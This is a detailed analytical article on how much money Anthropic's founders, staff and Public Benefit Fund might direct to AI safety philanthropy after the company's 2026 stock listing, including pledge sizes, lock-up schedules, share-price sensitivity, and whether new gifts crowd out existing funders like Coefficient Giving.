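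Anthropic's listing was far from certain when most of the forecasters wrote. In December 2025 the median listing date on a prediction market, where people trade on future events, was June 2027. One participant in the discussion of Kaufman's post saw a 50% chance that Anthropic would never list. By March 2026 traders on another market put the chance of a listing that year at 67%. In April an Anthropic employee cautioned readers that hardly anyone inside the company could know whether it would list, and advised them not to make career decisions that depended on a listing.

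### Do newly rich donors follow through?

Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, doubted Ransohoff's payout rate. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), by the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, quotes his objection that very rich people typically give away about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, Ransohoff's pool would yield $4.4 billion a year instead of $37 billion. Geneva Global agrees with Allardice and cites the journalist Michael Kavate, who found virtually no major billionaires except MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney who had consistently spent 10% or more of their fortunes a year.

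The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Allardice's is a share of everything a rich person owns and Ransohoff's is a share of money already meant for charity. A founder who has promised 80% of her wealth and gives 1.2% of her total wealth each year pays out 1.5% of what she promised. An employee who has promised a quarter of her shares and gives 1.2% of all her shares each year pays out 4.8% of what she promised.

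The average also includes billionaires who never promised to give, so 1.2% is a cautious estimate for employees in Anthropic's matching programme, who lose the match if they don't give. It is a better guide to the founders, because no match that outsiders know of depends on whether they keep their pledge.

According to Transformer, earlier technology billionaires rarely turned to charity until long after their companies had gone public, and many waited until they retired. Mark Zuckerberg, Moskovitz and their wives started sooner, setting up their philanthropies around the time Facebook went public. David Callahan of Inside Philanthropy thinks they changed what people expect of rich founders. He also thinks Anthropic's founders will eventually keep their pledge, because they will have more money than they could sensibly leave to their children.

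Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told KSL that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expected AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors, because they see great danger and great promise in AI. Ben Morton Wright, who founded the consultancy Global Philanthropic, supported the founders' pledge but told Spear's that he had not seen "hard evidence of billions being committed". In the autumn of 2026, most employees still could not sell their shares, so the lack of large gifts was weak evidence of what they would do later.

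A belief that AI will soon transform the economy can also be a reason to wait. The forecaster who divided Anthropic by type of owner estimated how much money, invested today, would pay for all AI safety nonprofits until machines far surpass human abilities. The estimate assumed that nonprofits need $1.5 billion a year now and 60% more each year, while well-chosen investments double in value every year. The sum required is then

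$1.5 billion / (ln 2 − ln 1.6) = $6.7 billion

On these assumptions, a small part of the promised money would be enough, and donors who delay lose little as long as their investments keep doubling. These conclusions depend almost entirely on that rate of return. If investments grow by only 20% a year, the nonprofits' needs grow faster than the money, and no fixed sum would fund them indefinitely. The forecaster still thought donors were giving too little, because good projects were going unfunded.

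Donors can also change their minds about what is worth funding. Some forum participants worried that employees would become more selfish as they grew rich, and could think of few people under 40 who had given away tens of millions of dollars after a windfall. Others expected Anthropic's leaders to become less selfish, because each extra dollar adds less to a person's own comfort. Neither side had data on people who had made similar pledges.

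### Competition from other causes

Even donors who give generously and soon may prefer causes other than AI safety. By the Financial Times's count, more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Giving What We Can divides its work among global health and development, animal welfare, and risks to humanity, which include pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. If these employees divided their gifts equally among the three areas, AI safety would get less than a third.

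Each of these causes has organisations that want the money. GiveWell has directed more than $2.6 billion since 2011, mostly to well-tested health programmes, so a busy donor can give it a large sum without doing much research. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing influenced many effective altruists, told KSL that the new wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime" opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. Woo reported in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that groups working on less popular causes, such as the welfare of shrimp and wild animals, were preparing too.

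Wealth that donors have not committed to charity could go to politics instead. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who support AI safety rules. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to four such candidates. The amounts are still small, but someone who cares about AI safety might reasonably prefer funding election campaigns to funding research, and charity records would not show those donations.

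Some evidence points in the other direction. Pirate Wires reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down. People who publicly ask for limits on their own employer probably care more about AI safety than most rich donors do. But signing a statement is easier than donating money, and the number of signatories does not show how many shares they own.

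Ransohoff's figures for Anthropic make it possible to see how much depends on the two least documented factors. Her pool of $150 billion would produce these yearly AI safety grants if donors kept all their promises:

| Payout rate | A tenth to AI safety | A fifth to AI safety | Half to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (the sceptics' rate for a founder) | $0.2B | $0.5B | $1.1B |
| 5% | $0.8B | $1.5B | $3.8B |
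| 10% (Ransohoff's rate) | $1.5B | $3.0B | $7.5B |

Coefficient Giving was on pace to give just over $1 billion in 2026. At the sceptics' payout rate, Anthropic's donors would match that only if about half of their grants went to AI safety. If a fifth did, they would need a payout rate of about 3.3%, which is well below Ransohoff's 10% but more than twice the sceptics' rate.

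## What Anthropic's stock market listing revealed, October to December 2026

Until October 2026, outsiders had to guess how many shares Anthropic's founders and staff had promised to charity. To sell shares to the public, Anthropic then had to publish a prospectus, a legal document describing a company's owners, finances and risks. It gives share counts for the founders' pledge and the staff matching programme, and those shares have had a market price since 19 November. These figures replace several of the forecasters' guesses, but they don't show how fast donors will grant the money or how much of it AI safety groups will get.

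### From the announcement to the first weeks of trading

On 18 October Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Its prospectus, published on 26 October, showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. On 18 November it set the price at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78. According to KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), the company sold 956 million shares and the seven founders sold more than 23 million. Private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total to more than $107 billion, the most any listing has raised.

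Trading began the next day. The shares opened at $111.50, fell back within half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They soon dropped below the listing price and reached a low of $73.85 on 25 November. On 4 December they closed at $126.00, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report.

Anthropic's shares rose 16% on Monday 30 November, their largest daily gain in the week to 4 December. That day Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next large model by six weeks to develop it safely. Anthropic's addition to share indices that many funds track also helped raise the price, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

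Anthropic's share price rose by half, from $83 to $126, but the company's value in news reports rose only from about $1.5 trillion to $1.66 trillion. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes the first figure as "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. The second figure seems to leave those out. On a fully diluted basis, Anthropic was worth about $2.3 trillion on 4 December. Counting the charitable pools in shares avoids this confusion.

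### The Public Benefit Fund

The fund holds about 847 million shares, worth $70 billion at the listing price and $107 billion at $126 a share. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a limited liability company. According to Sultan and Shah in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, the plan still needed stockholders' approval when Anthropic announced it, and the company promised details of the fund's governance in the following months. Anthropic's managers and board control the money unless the company hands the decisions to someone else.

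According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of that board's directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic wants them to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They could influence the fund through the directors they elect, but this would give them much less control than choosing its grants.

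Because Anthropic owns the fund, the 5% is so far closer to a budget than to a completed gift. Unlike shares in a donor-advised fund, shares that Anthropic moves into an entity it owns stay within the company, and nobody outside benefits until the fund sells them or gives them away.

For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, the board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund. Anthropic had not yet disclosed the baseline in October, but UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* identifies it as the listing price, which puts the first threshold at $124.50 a share. Anthropic's share price first passed that level on 4 December. It is unclear whether one day above the threshold is enough, and the board does not have to add any shares. Adding 2% would give the fund roughly 360 million more shares, worth about $46 billion at $126 each. The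 second threshold would be $166 if each step is half the listing price, or $186.75 if each step is 50% above the one before.

Anthropic said the fund could be used for a range of purposes, including large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers affected by AI. An AI safety charity could apply for a donation, but Anthropic has not reserved any money for the field. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions in any country. A charity that both studies AI policy and lobbies for new laws might therefore be unable to spend a grant from the fund on lobbying.

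The $200 million for research on how AI affects workers was an earlier promise by Anthropic, which the fund may add to, although UA.News describes it as the fund's first commitment. In October, Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) quoted a statement in which Anthropic mentioned the $200 million as money it had already committed and argued that "bolder approaches may be needed". The Reuters report *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026), also from October, calls the commitment "previously announced". Anthropic's gift of $50 million to the city of San Francisco in November didn't come from the fund either. As of early December, there was no sign that the fund had made any grants.

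### Staff pledges and the shares that match them

Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match gifts that employees pledged before 30 September 2026. UA.News reports that TechCrunch, using a price of about $95 a share, estimated that staff may have pledged $23 billion and that the company's match may add $53 billion. TechCrunch's headline total of about $156 billion also includes $80 billion for the Public Benefit Fund but excludes the founders' pledge.

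At $95 a share, $23 billion is 242 million shares. The company's match is more than twice as large because early staff have the three-to-one match, while newer staff have one-to-one. If x is the fraction of the 550 million matching shares that go to three-to-one matches, then (in millions of shares)

550x / 3 + 550(1 − x) = 242

and x is 0.84. Early staff would then have pledged 154 million shares, which Anthropic matches with 462 million. Newer staff would have pledged 88 million, which it matches with another 88 million.

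The 84% is calculated from TechCrunch's $23 billion estimate, so it is only as reliable as that figure. But the 550 million reserved shares limit the possible total. Staff would have promised 183 million shares if every pledge had a three-to-one match, or 550 million if every pledge had a one-to-one match, so gifts and match together must lie between about 733 million and 1.1 billion shares. TechCrunch's estimate implies 792 million, near the bottom of that range.

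The rules on insider selling also help estimate how much of Anthropic its staff owned, which forecasters had guessed was anywhere from 6% to 24%. Employees and directors could sell 10% of their locked-up shares on the first trading day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* puts the maximum for that day at 316 million shares. That implies total holdings of about 3.2 billion shares, or 19% of the company before the listing. The figure for current staff is probably lower, because the 316 million includes shares held by former employees, consultants and possibly some other shareholders.

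On this estimate, the 242 million pledged shares are about 8% of what staff own, or 25% including the company's match. One forecaster had put the pledges at 65%. Staff therefore seem to own more of Anthropic than most forecasters assumed, and to have pledged a smaller fraction of their holdings than the more hopeful forecasters expected.

### The founders' pledge

In the prospectus, the founders promise "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic", which clarifies that the pledge covers only their stock in the company, not all their wealth. The pledge is revocable and doesn't specify when the founders will give or to whom. They may use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles.

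Reports of the pledge's value range from about $80 billion to $112 billion because they use different share prices. The seven founders together own about 1.69 billion shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the price from Anthropic's last private funding round, just under $59 a share, which valued the founders' stock at $99.3 billion and 80% of it at $79.4 billion. KSL used the listing price of $83 and got $112 billion. At $126 a share, the pledge is worth about $170 billion, so the rise in share price alone more than doubled its value in six weeks.

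Founders of listed companies often keep their shares because selling them would reduce their voting power, but Anthropic's founders have less reason to do so. Together they own an entity whose single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, though not on the directors whom the trust elects. Sataua explains that a founder remains a member as long as she keeps 2% of the ordinary shares she held at the listing. She could therefore give away 98% of her stake, well over the promised 80%, without losing her say over those votes.

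### Does it add up to 20%?

In October Anthropic said that the fund, the founders' pledge and the staff programme together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to public purposes. If 847 million shares are 5% of the company, it had about 16.9 billion shares in total before the listing. The known pools can be measured against that number:

| Pool | Shares | Part of Anthropic before the listing |
|---|---|---|
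| Public Benefit Fund | 847M | 5.0% |
| Founders' pledge | 1,352M | 8.0% |
| Shares reserved to match staff gifts | 550M | 3.2% |
| Staff pledges, by TechCrunch's estimate | 242M | 1.4% |
| All (rounded separately) | 2,991M | 17.7% |

About 400 million shares are missing, some of which staff and the company may already have given away. TechCrunch's estimate probably excludes those, because Anthropic has no need to reserve shares for gifts it has already matched. Employees had certainly given some shares away earlier, since their donor-advised funds sold $250 million of Anthropic shares in early 2026.

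Gulf News reports that Anthropic had a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million and an adjusted profit of $2.46 billion, which excludes staff pay in shares and "non-cash charitable contributions". Those two items therefore totalled about $3 billion. Even if all of it had been charity, it would have bought only about 50 million shares at the last private price, so one quarter's gifts can't explain the whole gap. Gifts from earlier years may account for more of it. The rest could be rounding, since a company might well describe 18% as "roughly 20%".

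The four pools total $377 billion at $126 a share. Charities can't count on that sum, because nearly all of it has been promised but not yet given.

### What the staff pool could pay for

The staff pool is the most promising source of money for AI safety groups. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of it will go to AI safety research and organisations linked to effective altruism, though UA.News gives no percentages.

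The pool's 792 million shares were worth $69 billion at $87.64 each, close to the price on 23 November. If donors granted 5% of that each year and gave a tenth of the grants to AI safety, the field would receive about $350 million, almost exactly what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. If they granted 20% each year and gave 30% of the grants to AI safety, it would receive $4.2 billion, about four times Coefficient Giving's pace for 2026.

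By 4 December the pool was worth $100 billion, and the same low and high cases came to $500 million and $6 billion a year. The high figure is 12 times the low one because its payout rate is four times as high and its AI safety share is three times as large.

It is more useful to ask how much of the grantmaking would have to go to AI safety for Anthropic's staff to match Coefficient Giving's pace of about $1 billion a year:

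| Payout rate | Yearly grants for all causes at $126 | AI safety share needed at $126 | AI safety share needed at $87.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5B | 20% | 29% |
| 10% | $10B | 10% | 14% |
| 20% | $20B | 5% | 7% |

These thresholds are fairly low. The only published forecast of AI safety's share put it at about a fifth of what donors had promised. If that is right, a payout rate of 5% would be enough at the December price. Donor-advised funds as a whole have recently had payout rates above 20%, though new accounts may pay out much more slowly at first. The calculation also assumes that employees have transferred everything they pledged, but the lock-up prevents most of them from doing so before 2027.

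The founders could also match Coefficient Giving, but they would probably need a stronger preference for AI safety. If they give 1.5% of the promised amount each year, the sceptics' rate, they will grant about $2.6 billion a year across all causes at $126 a share. They would have to give about 39% of that to AI safety to reach $1 billion.

### When the shares can move

Anthropic's lock-up ends in many steps. The table shows the main ones, based on Financial Express's account of the preliminary prospectus and later details from Gulf News and Mint. It omits some smaller steps in 2027. Calendar dates are counted from 18 November, when Anthropic set the offering price.

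| When | Main holders | Most shares released |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Staff and non-founder directors, for 10% of their shares | 316M |
| 15 December 2026 to 2 February 2027, in four steps | Investors with less than 0.5% of the company | About 1.3B |
| Just after the 2026 annual results | Staff, for another 35%, and other holders | 1.7B |
| Just after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or by 17 May 2027 | Founders, for up to 29%, and other holders | 3B |
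| Just after the results for the third quarter of 2027, or by 18 November 2027 | Founders, for the rest, and other holders | 1.9B |

These numbers are upper limits on what holders may transfer, and many will keep their shares. The third row assumes that Anthropic's first results as a listed company will be its annual results. Michael Kramer, a market strategist quoted by Financial Express, expects them in January.

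After the first two releases, most employees who want to sell shares need a written trading plan that fixes the number, price and date in advance. American rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic has extended this to 60 days for many employees. Mint reports that the company wants to reduce the risk of insider trading so that managers can talk to staff more openly.

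Small gifts of shares could have begun on the first trading day. If everyone in the matching programme had transferred a tenth of their pledge, charitable accounts would have received 24 million shares from staff and 55 million from the company, worth $10 billion at the December price. There is no evidence that this happened, and many employees cannot give most of their shares until spring 2027. If staff have transferred 45% of their pledges by then, and Anthropic has matched them, the accounts would hold about $45 billion. Yearly AI safety grants would then be roughly $225 million in the low case and $2.7 billion in the high case.

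The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the listing for nearly $2 billion before fees, and at least one of them planned to donate within weeks, KSL reported on 23 November. That donation could be the first large gift after the listing. The founders can't give away their locked shares until spring 2027, when the first release will happen by 17 May at the latest. They could then transfer about 490 million shares, worth $62 billion at $126 a share. That would cover more than a third of their pledge, although they may sell some of them and keep the money.

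Investors with less than 0.5% of Anthropic can start selling their shares on 15 December 2026. If an established AI safety donor such as Jaan Tallinn has a stake below that limit, he could sell part of it to fund grants months before most employees can.

### Dependence on one share price

If the share price halved from its level of 4 December, the pools would shrink as follows:

| Pool | At $126 | At $63 |
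|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $107B | $53B |
| Founders' pledge | $170B | $85B |
| Shares reserved to match staff gifts | $69B | $35B |
| Staff pledges | $30B | $15B |

A fall to $63 would put the shares only 15% below their low of 25 November. In the nine days after that low, the staff pool gained about $41 billion, roughly forty times what Coefficient Giving was on course to commit to AI safety in all of 2026. A charity that set its budget as a fixed percentage of the pool would have had to revise that budget almost daily.

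If the share price halved, the Public Benefit Fund would have little prospect of growing, because the price would have to almost double to reach $124.50 again. Employees would keep their matching ratio, but each gift would pay for half as much work and bring a smaller tax deduction. The founders could wait several years for a recovery without breaking their pledge, which has no deadline.

If the share price halved, Coefficient Giving would also regain some of its lead. Suppose the staff pool pays out 10% a year and a tenth of that goes to AI safety. At $126 a share, that provides about $1 billion a year for AI safety, the same as Coefficient Giving. At $63, it provides about $500 million, and Coefficient Giving's portion of their combined grants rises from half to two thirds. To keep up, Anthropic's donors would have to double either their payout rate or the fraction they give to AI safety.

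Events at other companies can also move Anthropic's share price. *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports that AI shares fell when Nvidia briefly removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and that his return helped start the recovery. But on 4 December, a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets pushed down Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft, while Anthropic reached a record. The OpenAI Foundation's stake therefore gives the field some protection against bad news about Anthropic alone, though much less against a general loss of confidence in AI.

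Heavy selling by insiders could lower the share price. Only about 6% of Anthropic's shares trade freely, and the four charitable pools together hold three times as many shares as the listing sold. Kramer pointed to Cerebras, an AI chip company whose shares fell after its insiders became free to sell. But ordinary grantmaking from the staff pool probably wouldn't lower the price much. Paying out 5% to 20% of the pool each year would mean selling 40 million to 158 million shares a year, fewer than the roughly 244 million that investors had been trading on an average day, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*.

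Donors can protect their grantees by selling early. If the staff's charitable accounts sold a third of their shares and kept the proceeds in cash, they would lose a third of their value instead of half if the price later halved. But donors who sell early miss any later gains on those shares. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, sold 830,000 shares for $75 million on 27 November. A week later they would have fetched $105 million. Employees who expect gains like that have a reason to leave even their donated shares unsold, which exposes the charities they mean to support to a fall in the price.

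## Whether new money adds to existing grants or replaces them

If Anthropic's staff gave AI safety groups $1 billion in 2027, the groups might not have $1 billion more to spend, because Coefficient Giving already pays for much of their work and could give them less. It does not seem to have published a rule for adjusting its AI safety grants when other donors give. The best evidence of how it would respond is an old case from global health, several statements about its plans, and its AI safety commitments, which nearly tripled in 2026 while most of the new donors were still waiting to sell their shares.

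### How much of a gift the main funder offsets

Suppose a research group's main funder tops up whatever others give until the group has $5 million a year, and a new donor gives $1 million. Crowding out is complete if the funder sticks to that target, but it may choose to offset only part of the gift. Let φ (phi) be the fraction of a gift g that the funder offsets. Then

gain to the group = (1 − φ) × g

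money freed for the funder's next-best use = φ × g

If φ is 0.5, the group gains $500,000 and the funder has $500,000 to spend elsewhere. The donor loses little if she thinks the funder's next choice is almost as good as her own, but she loses the value of half her gift if she thinks that choice is worthless.

In 2014 the charity evaluator GiveWell had to choose a value of φ for a real gift, a case it described in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*. A donor had told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6.3 million that season, while the donor would have supported a target as high as $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully accounted for the planned gift, it would have steered $1 million less to SCI, which would have ended up with $6.3 million (φ = 1). If the donor had not mentioned the plan until the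 end of the season, SCI would have had $7.3 million (φ = 0). GiveWell set the target halfway between, at $6.8 million, so φ was 0.5.

The donor's openness therefore cost SCI $500,000. Anthropic employees who ask Coefficient Giving for advice are in a similar position, because Coefficient Giving learns what they plan to give and also recommends the main funder's grants.

A year later, GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three policies that Good Ventures could follow towards thousands of small donors: filling whatever gap they left (φ = 1), matching their gifts dollar for dollar (φ = −1), and paying a fixed share whatever they did (φ = 0). GiveWell chose the fixed share because donors who knew Good Ventures would fill every gap would have had no reason to give. Good Ventures was to provide $44.4 million, enough to cover the most urgent gaps in full and half of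 the total. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objected that small donors had not begun to hold back, so there was no need to treat them as opponents. GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped the formula in 2016.

A fixed share can also offset gifts, only more slowly. *Annual splitting of funding gaps* (2016) points out that a gap nobody fills one year may come back the next. Suppose the main funder pays half of a charity's gap each year and the unfilled part carries over. A gift of $1 million makes next year's gap $1 million smaller, so the funder pays $500,000 less. It pays $250,000 less the year after, then $125,000 less, and the reductions eventually add up to the whole gift. If the funder pays a share s of each gap and a fraction c of any unfilled gap carries over, then

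φ = sc / (1 − (1 − s)c)

When s is 0.5, φ is 1 if everything carries over, one third if half does, and 0 if nothing does. Gifts for expansion are easy to offset later because a research group can usually hire its next engineer a year late. A gift that keeps a group from closing this month is much harder to offset.

In AI safety, φ probably varies a great deal between grantees. It can even be negative for a group that caps the share of its budget that comes from Good Ventures, since Coefficient Giving can then give more only when other funders do.

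The value of an offset gift also depends on when the funder spends the money it saves. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI teams would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and without that person the money would usually sit unspent for another year. Money that a new donor frees could sit unspent too. A donor who finds and vets a project in Coefficient Giving's place also frees its staff time, which is scarcer than its money.

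*Calculating how much small donors funge* models a worse case, in which the large funder never spends the money that small gifts free up because artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) comes first. The model covers Open Philanthropy's global health giving. If there is a 50% chance of such AI by 2039, a small gift to a charity that meets the funder's bar for funding does only 55% of the good the donor expected. If there is a 50% chance by 2030, it does about 35%. The post's author believes the effect is real but probably smaller than these figures.

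### Why two large funders may both hold back

When two large funders want to support the same research group, each has a reason to let the other pay. Suppose each funder has $1 million to give, and the group needs exactly $1 million. Each values the fully funded group at 10. Each also has a second choice that the other doesn't care about, and values giving $1 million to it at 8. If both are willing to pay for the group, each gives it $500,000 and puts the other $500,000 into its second choice, for a total value of 10 + 4 = 14. A funder that waits spends its full $1 million on its second choice, so if the other funder pays for the group, the one that waited gets 10 + 8 = 18.

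| | Funder B pays | Funder B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Funder A pays | A gets 14, B gets 14 | A gets 10, B gets 18 |
| Funder A waits | A gets 18, B gets 10 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

A does better by waiting if it is sure that B will pay (18 instead of 14), and by paying if it is sure that B will wait (10 instead of 8). Usually A has to guess the chance, p, that B will pay. Paying is then worth 10 + 4p to A and waiting is worth 8 + 10p, so waiting is better when p is above one third. If each funder thinks the other will probably pay, both will wait, and the group will get nothing even though it was the first choice of both. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* also describes this outcome.

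GiveWell's solution for two donors was to be honest with each other and split the funding gap. Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation could feasibly do this. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger said that the two overlapped in several areas, including AI resilience, and that Coefficient Giving tried to share notes. Coordination is much harder with hundreds of Anthropic employees who have not decided what to fund, though pooled funds would reduce the number of people who have to agree. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient Giving would become, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals.

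A funder can also end the waiting by committing first. Good Ventures finalised its 2014 grants to GiveWell's charities before most individuals gave in December, so nobody could gain by waiting. Most Anthropic employees cannot commit first, because the lock-up prevents them from transferring most of their shares before spring 2027. So for now, the established funders mainly determine whether a shared favourite goes unfunded.

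### When the freed money goes to bed nets

If a funder supported only AI safety, an offset gift would at least stay in the field. Coefficient Giving also funds global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. Let β (beta) be the fraction of the freed money that it keeps in AI safety. A gift g then enlarges the field by

g × (1 − φ(1 − β))

For $1 billion of new gifts, the field grows by these amounts:

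| Fraction offset (φ) | None of the freed money stays (β = 0) | Half stays (β = 0.5) | All stays (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $750M | $875M | $1,000M |
| 0.5 | $500M | $750M | $1,000M |
| 1 | $0 | $500M | $1,000M |

If Anthropic's donors pay for $1 billion of AI safety work and Coefficient Giving moves $1 billion from AI safety to bed nets and chicken welfare, total funding for AI safety would stay the same. The field would still have more funders, so a refusal from Coefficient Giving would do less damage.

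Coefficient Giving's general method makes it likely that new gifts to AI safety would lead it to move some of its own money elsewhere. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger explained that it has historically tried to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them, which means moving money to where an extra dollar would do more good. New gifts would fund some of the best remaining AI safety projects, so Coefficient Giving's next dollar there would do less good and the case for spending it elsewhere would improve. Berger also wrote that the organisation still faced some zero-sum budget decisions between funds. But because it only sometimes equalises returns across causes, it could keep a separate AI budget, and Berger expected to focus less on trade-offs between funds as nearly all of them grew.

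GiveWell's health programmes would be the easiest place to put a large sum of freed money. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to them from $175 million to $1 billion. It explained in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that delegating the money to GiveWell let it give more with little administrative work. Coefficient Giving also expected extra money to reduce returns more slowly at GiveWell than in its own other health and welfare grants, so a small change in its funding bar can move a lot of money to GiveWell.

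There is no sign yet that Coefficient Giving's $825 million increase for global health reduced its funding for AI safety, though most of the new donors have yet to give. AI safety's budget grew by about $650 million in the same year, and its share of the organisation's giving rose from about a third in 2025 to a little under half. Coefficient Giving called the global health increase a one-off surge. Its main reason was that it expected Good Ventures and other donors to give much more to global health in later years, and it wanted to fill worthwhile funding gaps before then.

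Money that moves this way still does good. Coefficient Giving's new bar for health grants is one year of healthy life saved per $100, so $1 million granted at that bar saves 10,000 years of healthy life. A donor who cares equally about global health and AI safety might not mind the shift, but one who gave up half her shares because she fears an AI catastrophe probably would.

### Coefficient Giving's own budget so far

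In March 2026 Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would spend time creating new organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. By late summer Coefficient Giving was on pace for more than $1 billion. Its first reason for the increase was the possibility that transformative AI would arrive sooner, and its second was the expected wave of new donors, since organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use large sums well.

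Some of the grants were multi-year commitments. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three years, more than double what it got in the previous four. Grants like these lower φ for a while, because Coefficient Giving has promised the money before it knows what anyone else will give. When the grants end, Coefficient Giving can take the new donors into account.

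The expectation of new money has therefore increased the main funder's AI safety spending so far rather than crowding it out, though it could still lead to cuts later. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving argued that funders with cash now should spend earlier because other funders will have cash later. The argument was about health and welfare, but it would apply to AI safety too.

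Suppose the main funder has $10 billion to spend on AI safety over ten years, or $1 billion a year. It expects new donors to give another $1 billion a year from the third year on, which brings the total to $18 billion. To keep the field's income steady at $1.8 billion a year, it gives $1.8 billion in each of the first two years and $800 million a year after that. The new donors add $8 billion over the decade, but their arrival would look like complete crowding out, because the main funder cuts its grants by $1 billion in the same year. If they never give, the field's income drops to $800 million a year from the third year, less than the $1 billion it would have had if the main funder had not counted on them.

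Coefficient Giving has acknowledged this risk. The money it expects depends on much the same uncertain factors as the outside forecasts, and it thought the amount was as likely to be much more than expected as to be little or nothing. All these plans predate Anthropic's listing, and no newer AI safety budget was public by early December.

Measuring φ will be difficult even after the new donors start giving, because Anthropic's share price affects how much both they and Moskovitz and Tuna can give. Good Ventures' assets grew by about half between the end of 2023 and December 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Moskovitz and Tuna also moved their Anthropic shares, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that their spokesman would not name the nonprofit.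 If Anthropic's share price rises, the couple may give more when the company's staff do. Their grants to a group could then rise even if each dollar from staff reduces them a little.

### Giving before the new money comes

Jeff Kaufman argued in December 2025 for giving before the new donors arrive. In his example, other donors give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to divide between the two years.

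One way to test his conclusion is to assume *logarithmic returns*, which means that each doubling of a charity's budget does the same amount of additional good. The total good is then ln(this year's budget) + ln(next year's budget), and the last column shows how much Kaufman adds to it:

| Kaufman's choice | This year | Next year | Good he adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All next year | $1.0M | $10.2M | 0.020 |
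| Half each year | $1.1M | $10.1M | 0.105 |
| All this year | $1.2M | $10.0M | 0.182 |

Giving everything now does 1.7 times as much good as splitting it and nine times as much as waiting. If he invested the money instead, it would have to grow tenfold in a year to do as much good. The calculation also leaves out his point, learned from running a biosecurity project, that programmes take time to grow, so money this year would also help a charity use next year's $10 million well.

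Critics replied that the money might come late or never. Under logarithmic returns, that possibility is only a weak reason to split the money across both years. If other donors give $1 million again next year, giving everything now adds 0.182, which is just 4% less than the 0.191 from splitting it. Giving now is the better choice as long as the chance of the $10 million is above about 10%. It would be a serious mistake only if funding fell. If other donors gave $500,000 next year, splitting the money would do about 50% more good than giving it all now. FTX's grantees experienced a fall like that in 2022, and a crash in AI shares could cause another.

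Kaufman's "next year" is almost over, and Anthropic's staff have not yet given on a large scale. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told KSL that spending charitable money well is "not an automatic step". But AI safety funding rose steeply in 2026, mostly because Coefficient Giving spent more. A donor who followed Kaufman's advice in December 2025 was probably right about the timing, though the money came from a different source.

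Early gifts may also just replace money the main funder would have given. The worst case for Kaufman's argument is that the funder cuts its own grant by some fraction of what he gives this year, but doesn't cut it in response to what he gives next year. Even then, giving everything now helps the charity more than splitting the money across both years, as long as that fraction is below about 90%. If the funder offsets the same fraction in both years, the relative advantage of giving early stays about the same. An offset is therefore mostly a reason to choose a different grantee, and much less a reason to wait.

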